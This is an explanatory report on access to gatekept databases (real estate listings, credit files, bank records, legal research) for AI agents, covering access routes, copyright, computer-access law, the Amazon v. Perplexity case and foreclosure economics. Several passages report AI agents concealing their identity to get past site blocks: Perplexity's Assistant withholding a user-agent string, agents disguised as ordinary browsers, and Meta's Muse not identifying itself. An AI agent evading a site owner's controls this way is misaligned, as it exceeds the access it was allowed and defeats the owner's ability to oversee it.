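# Who controls the data AI agents need: listing services, credit bureaus, banks and legal databases

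## What are gatekept industry databases, and why do AI agents need them?

A gatekept industry database is a collection of records that a trade relies on and outsiders can use only with the holder's permission. Examples in the United States include databases of homes for sale, people's borrowing histories and their bank transactions, as well as lawyers' standard research tools. The holders built them for human professionals, who join or subscribe, accept the terms and log in. AI agents now need the same records, but many of the terms were written before these agents existed.

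An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task for a person by looking things up and taking actions. Definitions vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used systems. To be included, a system had to work with little supervision, break a broad goal into steps, act on its surroundings through software tools, and cope with vague instructions across related tasks. In practice, this meant it had to make at least three tool calls (requests to other software) without human help and be able to write to a computer as well as read from it. The write requirement is stricter than a discussion of data access needs, because a database holder must decide whether a program may read its records even if the program only looks things up.

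Suppose a buyer asks an agent to find a three-bedroom home, check what loan they qualify for, and review the purchase contract before they sign. A capable model can already explain how mortgages work and what a purchase contract usually contains. But it lacks information about the specific house, the borrower and, to a lesser degree, the law that governs the contract.

### Training and live lookup

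AI developers use data in two different ways. In training, a developer runs a very large body of text through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts that text well. The finished model retains general patterns and many facts, as they stood when the developer collected the text. In live lookup, the agent queries an outside source during a task and works from the answer.

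For the home buyer, live lookup matters far more. A house can go under contract the same afternoon the AI agent recommends it. The buyer's credit file and bank balance were never on the public web, so a model trained on all of it would still lack them. A newer or larger model does not solve this, because reasoning cannot recover facts that are too recent or too private to be in the training data.

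OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) compares ChatGPT's responses, with and without linked bank accounts, to the same request for a plan to save a little more over the next few months. Without the accounts, ChatGPT gave generic advice, such as cutting takeout from five times a week to two and looking for duplicate subscriptions. With them, it used the user's own spending, including about $1,620 on dining and drinks between February 1 and May 9, and proposed a dining cap of $450 a month. OpenAI chose this example to present its own product, and it also shows that live records do not guarantee sound arithmetic. The user had been spending roughly $500 a month on dining, so the cap would save about $50, but ChatGPT promised $150 to $250.

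General advice is even less of a substitute for missing data when a customer needs a loan. PYMNTS's *Plaid Gives Sierra’s AI Agents Live Access to Bank Accounts* (2026) describes a customer who asks an agent for help with refinancing. The agent explains the options but gets stuck once it needs real data. Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, and Plaid, which fetches bank data for apps, built a link that lets the agent ask during the conversation for permission to connect the customer's account.

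### The home: listing services

The buyer's agent first needs a current list of homes for sale. In the United States that means a multiple listing service, or MLS, a regional database in which competing real estate brokers pool their listings. Brokers began pooling listings on paper in the late 1800s. The country had 489 listing services in July 2026, according to *What is an MLS and How Many MLSs Are There?* from the Real Estate Standards Organization (RESO), which writes the industry's data standards. Other counts are lower because they treat several services on a shared platform as one.

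Brokers contribute the records, and a homeowner can get a house into the database only through a participating broker. Most listing services are owned by associations of Realtors, the profession's trade bodies, though groups of brokers own some directly. The National Association of Realtors describes listing services as private databases that real estate professionals create, maintain and pay for. Brokers and their real estate agents usually pay through dues. According to RESO, a listing service supplies data to its participating brokers and, with their approval, to technology partners. A firm that wants its AI agent to search the whole country may therefore have to satisfy many separate holders of the data.

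Zillow and Realtor.com are portals rather than listing services. They display listings with permission, and anyone can browse them for free. *Bright Needed Legal Threats to Stop AI Scrapers* (Williams, 2026) reports that chatbots have long been able to give a home's price and address and a link to the listing. A buyer's AI agent can therefore draw up a rough shortlist from public pages without anyone's permission. But it can't count on getting photographs or full descriptions, and it can't be sure that a page is still correct. It also won't see what brokers keep to themselves, such as private information about sellers and instructions for arranging a showing.

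Some database holders have chosen to make their data available through AI assistants. Zillow put an app inside ChatGPT in October 2025, and Realtor.com followed in 2026 (The Professions Cloud, *Home Search Moved Into ChatGPT*, 2026). A large European property network made its entire catalog available in ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search summaries (Palmquist, *Europe just connected listings directly to ChatGPT, Claude*, 2026).

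### The loan: credit bureaus and banks

To estimate how much the buyer can borrow, the agent needs records of how the buyer has handled debt and of what the buyer earns, owns and owes. These records are kept in different places.

Credit bureaus compile people's borrowing records and control the resulting files. They earn their money by selling reports and related services to firms. Three operate nationwide in the United States: Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. Lenders contribute the records voluntarily. The Congressional Research Service's *Consumer Credit Reporting, Credit Bureaus, Credit Scoring, and Related Policy Issues* (2023), a briefing for the US Congress, notes that a lender may choose which debts to report and to which bureau, so two bureaus' reports on one person are likely to differ. Borrowers usually neither supply the records nor buy the reports, and they generally have no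 say in whether a file on them exists.

Borrowers do have a right to see what is in it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees the industry, publishes its *List of consumer reporting companies* (2025) to help people use that right. A buyer can therefore get a report and give it to the agent, but the report starts going out of date immediately.

Even a fresh credit report would not be enough, because credit files generally contain nothing about income or assets, according to the Congressional Research Service. The agent has to get that information from the buyer's bank. The customer's deposits and payments create the account records, but the bank keeps them and runs the systems through which anyone else can reach them. Between the bank and the agent there is usually a data aggregator, a company such as Plaid that fetches customers' bank data and passes it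 to apps. By 2024, at least 100 million US consumers had authorized an outside firm to access their financial data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* (2025). Who should pay for this access is still in dispute. JPMorgan Chase told aggregators in 2025 that it would begin to charge them, and that September it reached an agreement with Plaid that includes a pricing structure. The two companies did not publish the terms.

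An agent needs these records to estimate reliably how large a mortgage a buyer can get. If a lender caps total monthly debt payments at 43% of gross income, a buyer who earns $9,000 a month can carry $3,870 in payments. If the buyer already pays $600 a month on a car and a student loan, $3,270 is left for the mortgage. An agent working from public sources can apply the formula and find typical interest rates, but it has to take the $9,000 and the $600 on the buyer's word. It also can't reliably determine the buyer's credit score, which affects both approval and price. Even with the records, the agent can only produce an estimate, because the lender will order its own report and make its own decision.

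Large AI companies have now closed part of this gap. ChatGPT's US users can link bank accounts through Plaid and, separately, credit report data through Experian. The bank link covered more than 12,000 institutions at its launch in May 2026. It lets ChatGPT read balances, transactions, investments and debts, but not see full account numbers or make changes to an account. Chen (2026) reported in *Claude Personal Finance vs. ChatGPT Finances* that Anthropic's Claude has a similar feature with different privacy settings.

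Such a link does not always let the model use the record. In August 2026 Experian began to show UK customers their own credit scores inside ChatGPT. Experian says that AI platforms could previously give only general answers from public sources. But the score appears in a panel that Experian controls and designed so that the model cannot access the number or use it in its replies. *ChatGPT users in the UK gain their 1250 Experian credit score* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Experian published no technical specification of the barrier and named no outside audit of it. The arrangement protects privacy, but it also means that a British buyer can look at the score while asking ChatGPT about mortgages and still get advice that doesn't take it into account, unless the buyer types it in.

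### The contract: legal research databases

The AI agent depends least on others' permission when it needs the contract, because the buyer already has the document and can upload it. But Wendy Gilch of the Consumer Policy Center, quoted in Real Estate News' *AI and real estate data* (2026), has warned that buyers and real estate agents put sensitive papers into commercial AI tools without fully understanding how the tools store or use them.

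The agent may lack the law that determines the wording's effect. For example, a financing contingency lets the buyer withdraw and recover the deposit if the loan falls through, but whether it protects this buyer can depend on a state statute and on how courts have read similar clauses. Lawyers look this up in legal research databases, which are searchable collections of statutes, court decisions and commentary. The two leading ones in the United States are Westlaw, owned by Thomson Reuters, and LexisNexis, owned by RELX. Legislatures and courts write most of the underlying material, and the publishers' editors add summaries, subject indexes and citators, which show whether later courts have followed or overruled a decision. The publishers control access, and law firms, companies, universities and government bodies pay for subscriptions.

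Much of the law itself is public, so an agent without a subscription can still do useful work. It can explain each clause in plain language, point out an unusual deadline, read the statute on the legislature's website and find many court decisions in free collections such as CourtListener. But if it finds a 1998 decision that favors the buyer, it has to work out for itself whether a later court overturned it, because the editors' notes that would warn a lawyer are available only to subscribers.

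### Four ways to reach the records

A data feed is a continuing, licensed supply of a database's records and updates to another firm's systems, where the firm's AI agent can search them. This suits home search because the agent has to compare thousands of properties quickly. The license contract limits what the firm may do with its copy. Real Estate News reports that listing services wrote their main display rules for brokers' websites and portals and did not foresee brokers passing the data to AI models. A broker with a valid feed may therefore be unsure whether its AI agent can use it.

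A connector is software that lets an AI assistant query an outside service. The records stay with the holder, and the agent gets answers to particular questions. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Anthropic introduced it because, according to its article *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, even the best models are "constrained by their isolation from data". Before MCP, developers had to build a separate link for every source. Under the protocol, a data holder runs a server that offers certain records or functions, and the AI application connects to it as a client. The standard sets how the two programs communicate, but the holder decides whether to run a server, what to offer and to whom.

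Scraping is the automated copying of data from web pages without a licensed feed. The buyer's agent might read hundreds of public listing pages and assemble its own table of prices. It doesn't need anyone's agreement beforehand, but the data's holder may object afterward. In the fall of 2025, Brian Schneider, the general counsel of Bright MLS, the largest US listing service, noticed that chatbots had begun to show multiple listing photographs along with the usual basic facts. He complained to the AI companies and, as Williams reports, all of them stopped without resisting. In May 2026, however, when reporters asked three chatbots for the descriptions and photographs of specific homes, ChatGPT and Gemini refused but Grok supplied the descriptions.

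The fourth way is credential sharing, in which a person gives an agent or app their username and password so that it can log in. The software can then access whatever the customer would see. In banking, this is often combined with scraping, in which the app copies the figures off the screen. The Congressional Research Service calls the practice more controversial than a connection through an application programming interface (API), a channel that the bank sets up for other software, and notes the added risks to security and privacy. APIs are most common at larger banks, because smaller ones may find them relatively expensive to build and maintain. A buyer who banks with a small credit union might therefore have no other way to give an agent live access.

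Feeds and connectors work only if the company holding the data cooperates. Scraping and shared passwords do not require its consent at the outset, so holders respond with technical blocks, contract terms and copyright claims. Even if the home buyer in the example approves every step, the agent can fail because a bank will not deal with its aggregator or a listing service will not license its developer. The buyer also has a stronger claim to the bank records, which describe the buyer's own money, than to the listings, which describe other people's houses and came from brokers who paid to pool them. For each of these databases, the question is whether the company that holds the data or the customer who needs it chooses the agent.

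## How can a database owner decide which agents get in?

A database holder can shut an AI agent out, or set conditions for access, through license terms, prices, technical blocks, copyright claims, exclusive deals or an agent of its own. Many holders combine several of these. In the United States nobody owns the facts in a database, so a holder's legal position depends heavily on whether the agent gets them from an open web page, a licensed copy or a customer's account.

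### The six levers

License terms give a database owner the finest control over access. The contract for a data feed might let a firm show the records on its website but forbid it to give them to an AI model, keep them after a search or merge them with another supplier's data. Terms written for websites can also exclude an agent by accident. If every listing must appear with the listing broker's name and a disclaimer, a voice assistant that reads out only the addresses may break the contract. The agent's maker can negotiate a separate license for AI use or work through a company that already has one. It can also query the data through the owner's connector without keeping a copy.

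A database owner can exclude an agent through pricing alone, because software may look things up far more often than people do. Suppose the owner charges five cents per lookup and an agent makes 40 lookups for each home search. A user who runs ten searches a month then costs the agent's maker $20 a month, which could be the user's whole subscription fee. A flat annual fee favors large developers, who can spread it over millions of users. A small developer might buy through an aggregator, or ask users to upload records they can get for free, such as their credit reports.

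Technical blocking often begins with robots.txt, a public file in which a website's operator lists the automated visitors it does not want. In August 2025 Amazon added six AI crawlers to its list, including bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and Mistral, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025). Juozas Kaziukėnas, the independent analyst who spotted the change, thought it came too late to stop AI training, because the datasets already contained Amazon's data. In November Modern Retail (2025) reported that Amazon had also added ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches live information for ChatGPT. Losing live access is more serious for a shopping agent than losing training data, because the agent needs current prices.

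A database owner can use a robots.txt file to ask agents to stay out, but this works only if the visiting software identifies itself and complies. Owners can also add real barriers, such as logins, limits on the number of requests, and tests to distinguish people from programs. An agent's maker can ask for permission or make the agent look like an ordinary browser. An agent that runs in a browser on the customer's own computer is especially hard to spot, because its requests come from the same computer as the customer's.

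Copyright claims are mainly a risk for agents that reproduce photographs and prose. Sometimes a complaint is enough to stop the copying, as when AI companies stopped showing Bright MLS's listing photographs after a complaint. An agent's maker can reduce the risk by having the agent report the facts in its own words and link to the original page for the pictures.

In an exclusive deal, the database owner licenses one AI company and promises to refuse its competitors. The deal may cover everything, or only one use or the first few months after a record appears. A competitor can look for a substitute or approach the people who contribute the records. For example, a home-search company could ask brokers for their listings directly, if the brokers' agreements with the listing service allow it.

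Finally, a database owner can build or buy an agent and give it fuller data than other agents get. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, bought the legal AI company Casetext in 2023. A rival without such data may do better with tasks that need several databases, such as matching homes for sale to a buyer's finances.

### Copyright and the facts in a database

US copyright law limits what a database owner can claim as its own. The leading case is *Feist v. Rural*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1991. Feist Publications wanted to produce a telephone directory covering eleven phone companies' territories. Ten of the companies licensed their listings, but Rural Telephone, a Kansas company that competed with Feist for yellow-pages advertising, refused. Feist used Rural's listings anyway. Its directory had 1,309 entries identical to Rural's, including four fictitious ones that Rural had planted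 to catch copying.

The Supreme Court ruled for Feist, holding that copyright protects only original work, which an author must create independently and with at least a little creativity. Someone who discovers or records a fact does not create it, so anyone may copy names, towns and phone numbers. Rural's alphabetical order was too obvious to count as creative. The Court also rejected the "sweat of the brow" theory, under which some lower courts had protected directories as a reward for the labor of compiling them.

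A compiler can still have copyright in an original selection or arrangement of facts. This protection is thin, because a competitor may take the facts themselves and organize them differently. In a home listing, the address, asking price and number of bedrooms are facts. The photographs are usually protected, as is a description with some originality. A list of "the ten best starter homes in Baltimore" might be protected as a selection, but anyone could still copy each home's price. Thomson Reuters's suit against Ross Intelligence concerns the same distinction in legal research, between public court decisions and the notes Westlaw's editors wrote about them.

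An agent may have to copy a whole page, including its protected parts, before it can pick out the facts. *Assessment Technologies v. WIREdata* (2003) gives some support for allowing this. WIREdata, a company owned by a listing service, wanted property details that Wisconsin towns kept in a copyrighted database program, and the program's maker objected. The federal appeals court in Chicago agreed that copyright protected the program's arrangement of the data, but held that the maker could not use that copyright to block access to facts the towns' assessors had collected. The court added that WIREdata could copy the arrangement if it had no other way to extract the facts. The towns, however, were willing to release their data. If an unwilling holder has put up a technical barrier, getting past it may also violate the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which prohibits circumventing measures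 that control access to copyrighted works.

### The European database right

The European Union protects some of the labor that *Feist* left unprotected. Under a 1996 directive, whoever makes a substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting a database's contents can prevent others from taking or reusing all of it or a substantial part. The contents need not be creative. Repeated, systematic copying of small parts can also infringe the right, so an agent could infringe it by taking a few records at a time all day. The right lasts 15 years, and a substantial new investment starts a new term, so a holder that constantly updates its database may keep its protection indefinitely.

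Money spent on creating data does not count toward qualifying for the EU's database right. The EU's Court of Justice set this limit in 2004, in a case where British racing authorities tried to stop the bookmaker William Hill from using their lists of races and runners. The authorities had drawn up the lists while organizing the races and had made no separate investment in collecting them. A bank might have the same difficulty with transaction records it generates by running accounts. A credit bureau would probably have a stronger claim, because it gathers files from many lenders and checks them.

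In *CV-Online Latvia v. Melons* (2021), the Court of Justice considered a search service much like the lookup part of an AI agent. CV-Online ran a website of job advertisements. Melons ran a search engine that indexed such sites, showed the job title, employer, place and date, and linked to the original advertisement. The Court held that the maker of a freely accessible database can forbid others to copy and index a substantial part of it, but only if this threatens the maker's chance of recovering its investment through the database's normal operation. The Court left the national judges to apply this test, and told them to weigh the maker's interest against the interest of users and competitors in access to information.

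On this reasoning, a home-search agent that sends buyers to a portal is in a better position than one that answers so fully that nobody visits the portal or sees its advertisements. The holder has to show a danger to its investment. In the United States, showing that danger would not give the holder a copyright claim over the facts.

After leaving the EU, Britain kept its own database right. Canada and Australia have no equivalent. In Australia, Telstra lost a copyright claim over its phone directories in 2010, largely because automated systems rather than human authors had compiled them.

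### Open pages and computer-access law

A US database owner that can't claim ownership of the facts may still object to how an agent entered its systems. The main federal statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an anti-hacking law from 1986. It covers people who access a computer "without authorization" or exceed the access they have. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under it, and private companies can sue.

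*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) narrowed the second category. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used his valid login to look up a license plate for money. This broke his department's rules, but the Supreme Court held that it did not violate the CFAA, because he was entitled to enter that part of the database, whatever his purpose. The Court described the test as whether the gates to a system are "up or down" for a given person. It did not decide whether only technical barriers, such as passwords, count under this test, or whether contracts and policies count too. The decision therefore leaves open whether an AI agent violates the CFAA by using a listing service that forbids agents in its terms but does not block them technically.

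*hiQ v. LinkedIn* dealt with pages that anyone can view without logging in. hiQ Labs scraped public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which workers might quit. LinkedIn told it to stop in 2017, and hiQ went to court to keep its access. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sided with hiQ in 2019. The Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of *Van Buren*, and it sided with hiQ again in 2022. The appeals court reasoned that anyone may view a public page, so there is probably no authorization for the site to withdraw. The ruling was preliminary and decided only whether hiQ should keep its access during the lawsuit. It does not bind courts elsewhere in the country, and it did not cover pages that require a login.

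### Why contracts often matter more

hiQ lost in the end. In November 2022 the trial judge found that LinkedIn's user agreement prohibited both hiQ's scraping and its contractors' use of fake accounts. The next month hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban. Its success under the anti-hacking law had not protected it from a claim that it broke a promise.

A database owner can use a contract to restrict the use of facts that copyright doesn't protect. ProCD spent more than $10 million combining some 3,000 telephone directories into a database, which it sold on disc. The consumer version came with a license that barred commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and sold access to the listings online. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the appeals court in Chicago assumed that copyright did not protect the listings under *Feist*, but enforced the license anyway. The Court of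 Justice reached a similar result in *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), a dispute with a flight-comparison site. It held that the database directive did not stop Ryanair from using a contract to restrict the use of its data, if neither copyright nor the database right protected that data.

A contract binds only those who agree to it, though. In January 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Meta's terms did not prevent Bright Data, a scraping company, from collecting public pages while logged out. That May, another judge in the same district dismissed similar contract claims by X, partly because X was trying to control material in which copyright law gave it no exclusive rights. That ruling is hard to reconcile with *ProCD*, and courts have not settled the disagreement. For now, contracts are weakest on open pages and much stronger where a customer has to accept terms to get an account.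 Many of the records an AI agent most needs are kept behind such accounts.

### Amazon v. Perplexity: the customer's login

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI search company, has produced the fullest answer so far to whether an agent needs the site owner's permission as well as the customer's to use the customer's account. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon from inside a user's account.

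The dispute began before Comet existed. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025) reports that Amazon had asked Perplexity to stop using shopping agents about a year earlier. Perplexity agreed, then started again with Comet. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity also declined to send a "user-agent string", a label that would have let Amazon recognize and block the Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California statute.

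Amazon argued that apps that buy things for customers should operate openly and respect a business's choice not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. Perplexity replied that a user's agent "works for you, not for Perplexity, and certainly not for Amazon" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity also accused Amazon of trying to protect its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertisements.

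On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order pending the outcome of the case. *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, explains that the user's permission did not make the agent's access lawful without Amazon's permission as well. Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the Ninth Circuit held in 2016 that a company could not keep entering Facebook accounts after Facebook had told it to stop, even with the users' consent. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that Chesney also ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained.

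Two appeals judges suspended the order within about a week, as SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reported. Critics thought the order gave site owners too much power. *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, objected that such reasoning turns the CFAA into a way to enforce whatever a platform prefers, though it accepted that Amazon's side also had an argument. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, has warned that under a broad reading of the law, a company could make research criminal just by sending a letter. It gave the example of researchers who open test accounts to see whether a site shows different housing offers to people of different races.

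#### The appeal

Three Ninth Circuit judges threw out the injunction on August 4, 2026. Their decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, when a user asks Comet's Assistant to find an item, the browser on the user's computer requests the page from Amazon. The Assistant then sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The judges took their clearest account of this process from EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and others joined. The News/Media Alliance (2026), a publishers' trade group, filed a brief supporting Amazon.

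Perplexity's servers did not contact Amazon's directly, so the panel concluded that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers. The Assistant had not done so either, since the statute applies to persons and the Assistant is a tool, which left the user as the one who had accessed them. The California claim failed for the same reason, although that statute defines access more broadly. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the defendant's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. McCarthy (2026) notes in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges were also concerned that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

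Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the Ninth Circuit panel. Amazon argued in part that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product, which the panel found weak and abstract, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

The panel did not decide whether a customer's permission overrides a site's refusal, because in its view Perplexity never entered Amazon's site and so needed no authorization under the CFAA. It also left open whether a customer who sends an agent against Amazon's wishes is authorized. In a footnote, the judges said that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. Goldman, a law professor, comments alongside McCarthy's article that Amazon might therefore have claims against the users themselves. He also cites a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against a company that supplied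 ticket-buying software to brokers, which suggests that a tool's maker may be liable under other legal theories.

Cooley points out that a company may be liable if it controls its agent more closely or if its own servers communicate with the website. The ruling is therefore less reassuring for a developer that runs its agent in its own cloud, or for a data aggregator that logs in to a bank from its own servers.

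#### Where the case stands

On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. On September 10, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). In the latest reported step, on September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers do, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Because the ruling depended on what those servers do, new evidence about them could reopen the anti-hacking claim. The September 21 filing returned the dispute to the district court, and no court had made a final decision on the merits.

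Meanwhile Amazon had used a quicker method against Meta. On the evening of September 20 it began to block Meta's new AI agent, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse could use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Users who sent Muse to Amazon then saw a pop-up message citing the terms they had accepted as customers.

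Muse runs on Meta's cloud platform, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), so it might not benefit from the Perplexity ruling. The ruling gives the agents it covers only a defense against one kind of lawsuit. The Ninth Circuit did not order Amazon to let agents in, and a site that can detect an agent can still turn it away.

### What each lever can stop

The table assumes US law unless it mentions another jurisdiction. Antitrust and open-data rules can override several of these levers.

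| Lever | Legal basis | Facts | Creative content | Logged-in access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License terms | Contract | Yes, against those who agreed; uncertain on open pages | Yes, against those who agreed | Yes; the holder can also close the account |
| Price | Freedom to set fees, by contract | Only for agents that cannot pay and have no other source | Same as for facts | Yes, if access requires payment |
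| Technical blocking | None needed to install a block; the CFAA or the 1998 copyright act may penalize evasion | In practice, until the agent finds another route | In practice, with added protection against circumvention | In practice; the CFAA is a weak basis when the user's own browser connects |
| Copyright claims | Copyright; also the database right in the EU and UK | No in the US; sometimes in the EU and UK | Yes, subject to exceptions such as fair use | No |
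| Exclusive deals | Contract | Only from that holder | Only from that holder | Only if the holder also refuses rivals' agents |
| The holder's own agent | General freedom to choose business partners | Only if the holder also restricts other routes | Same as for facts | Only if the holder also refuses rivals' agents |

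## When does an owner gain by shutting rival agents out?

A database owner that sells its own AI agent can sometimes gain by keeping its records away from a rival's agent, but it gives up the license fee the rival would have paid. Economists have argued since the 1970s about when the gain exceeds the lost fee.

Shutting rivals out in this way is called foreclosure. *A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2006) defines it as a dominant firm's use of its power in one market to restrict output in another. Here the first market is for access to the records, and the second is for the agents that use them. Foreclosure is complete if the owner refuses all access or sets a fee so high that it amounts to a "constructive refusal". It is partial if the owner supplies some firms on worse terms than others.

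Airline booking systems are an early example of partial foreclosure. Major US airlines developed the computer systems that travel agents used to look up flights. Smaller airlines were thought to pay high fees for access and to be listed low on the screen, where most travel agents did not look. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, the industry's regulator, tried to impose equal access but let the airlines keep the systems. A home-search agent that received listings a day late would be at a disadvantage similar to that of the smaller airlines.

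### Raising rivals' costs

An owner can profit from shutting rivals out even if none of them goes out of business. In *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, Krattenmaker and Salop (1986) proposed asking whether the conduct unavoidably and significantly raises competitors' costs and, if so, whether this lets the firm raise its own price above the competitive level. Suppose a listing database's owner makes a rival agent pay $10 more per household. If the owner's agent and the rival are the only good ones, the owner can probably raise its own price too. If five other agents get the same listings elsewhere, they will hold the price down, so competition isn't harmed even though the rival is. Krattenmaker and Salop expected few complaints to pass both steps, but they rejected the view that courts should ignore nearly all of them.

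Owners can also raise rivals' costs by lowering the quality of what they supply. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models a company that sells access to an AI model and also sells an application built on it. The company can give rival applications slower responses or fewer features. In the model it does so when

a × m × S × (1 − S + s) > p × r × e / q

The left side is the profit the company earns from customers it wins by widening the quality gap. It depends on how much the input matters to an application's quality (a), the company's profit margin on its own application (m), its market share (S) and each rival's share (s). The right side is the access revenue the company loses as rivals leave. It depends on the access fee (p), the probability that a rival enters (r), how sharply entry responds to quality (e) and the quality the rival gets (q). Besanson studied access to models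 rather than data, but a database owner faces the same trade-off when it decides how fresh or complete a rival's feed should be, and it gains less from degrading the feed when the access fee is higher.

### The one-monopoly-profit argument

In the 1970s the Chicago School legal scholars Robert Bork and Richard Posner argued that foreclosure theory was wrong about monopoly, because a household buys one final service and there is only one monopoly profit to earn from it. By their reasoning, an owner of an indispensable input can collect that profit through the input's price. It has no reason to exclude a better agent, because a better agent makes the input worth more.

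Farrell and Weiser (2003), in *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies*, illustrate this with a game console. Users value the console at $100 if independent companies compete to make its games, but at $70 if the console's maker monopolizes them. If the monopoly on games would bring in $20 per user, the maker is better off leaving the games to others, because it would have to cut the console's price by $30 to sell as many as before.

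The same reasoning applies to agents. Suppose a database owner sells its own agent, and a rival has a better one. Each household wants one agent and values the owner's at $100, the rival's at $120 with the data and the rival's at $40 without it. Serving a household costs either company $20, and competition keeps the price of agents without the data down to that cost.

If the owner refuses a license, a household can still pay $20 for an agent worth $40 and come out $20 ahead. The owner has to leave the household just as well off, so it can charge $80 for its own agent and earn $60 after costs.

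If the owner grants a license, the rival's agent is worth $100 more than it costs to run. The household must still get its $20 of that, which leaves $80 for the license fee. The rival charges the household $100, pays the owner $80 and spends $20 on service. The owner earns $80 instead of $60, so it licenses the rival even though its own agent loses every customer.

### How a fee cap can backfire

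Now suppose a regulator caps the $80 fee at $50 but leaves the owner free to refuse. The owner would earn $50 by licensing and still earns $60 by refusing, so it refuses. The household is no better off than before the cap, and nobody gets the better agent.

The result changes if the owner must license the data for $50. The rival then has to compete with the owner's own agent. The owner would sell that agent's service at any price above $70, but below that it would earn more by collecting the $50 license fee. Buying from the owner at $70 would leave the household $30 ahead, and the rival can match that only by charging $90 or less. With several licensed rivals, competition could push the price down to $70.

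| Rule | Owner's choice | Owner earns | Household gains | Rival earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, refusal allowed | License at $80 | $80 | $20 | $0 | $100 |
| $50 cap, refusal allowed | Refuse | $60 | $20 | $0 | $80 |
| $50 cap, duty to supply | License at $50 | $50 | $30 to $50 | $20 to $0 | $100 |

A fee cap without a duty to supply can therefore lead the owner to withhold the license. The owner would still grant it under a $70 cap, but would refuse if the cap were below $60, its profit from refusing. A regulator may not know that figure. The dispute over JPMorgan's data fees is partly about which of these rules should apply to banks.

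Farrell and Weiser call this problem Baxter's Law, after William Baxter, the US antitrust official who championed the breakup of AT&T's telephone monopoly. Regulators held down the price of local service, so AT&T could not charge more for it when other companies offered customers better phones or cheaper long-distance calls. According to its critics, AT&T instead denied those companies equal access to its network and made its profit on equipment.

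One proposed remedy, the efficient component pricing rule, caps the access fee at the price of the owner's own service minus the cost of providing it. In the example, the cap is $80 minus $20, or $60, and the owner earns the same whether it licenses or refuses. But Rey and Tirole warn that the rule often has little effect when nobody regulates the retail price. An owner that lists its agent at $100 could charge the full $80 again.

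A regulator could also cap both the owner's input price and its retail price. Kim, Nayeem and Yankelevich (2024), in *Price-Cap Regulation of Firms That Supply Their Rivals*, find that when a monopolist sells an essential input to a competitor, the competitor's entry can benefit consumers and both firms if the regulator caps both prices. In the agent example, a $65 cap on the price of the owner's own agent would reduce the owner's profit from refusal to $45, so it would prefer to license at $50.

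### Flat fees and promises

The one-monopoly-profit argument assumes that the owner can charge for each household the rival serves. This may be impossible if the rival keeps a full copy of the records and the owner cannot see how often the rival uses them. The owner then has to charge a flat annual fee.

Once the rival has paid a flat fee, the owner gets nothing more when the rival wins a customer, so it will cut its own agent's price to keep the household, to $20 if necessary. The household would then be $80 ahead, and the rival could match this only by charging $40 or less. That leaves the rival at most $20 per household after costs, so it won't pay more than that for the license. The owner earns $60 by refusing to license the data. It could still collect $80 if it withdrew its own agent and the rival trusted it to stay out. Metering is easier with a connector than with a bulk data feed,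 because the owner can count the queries.

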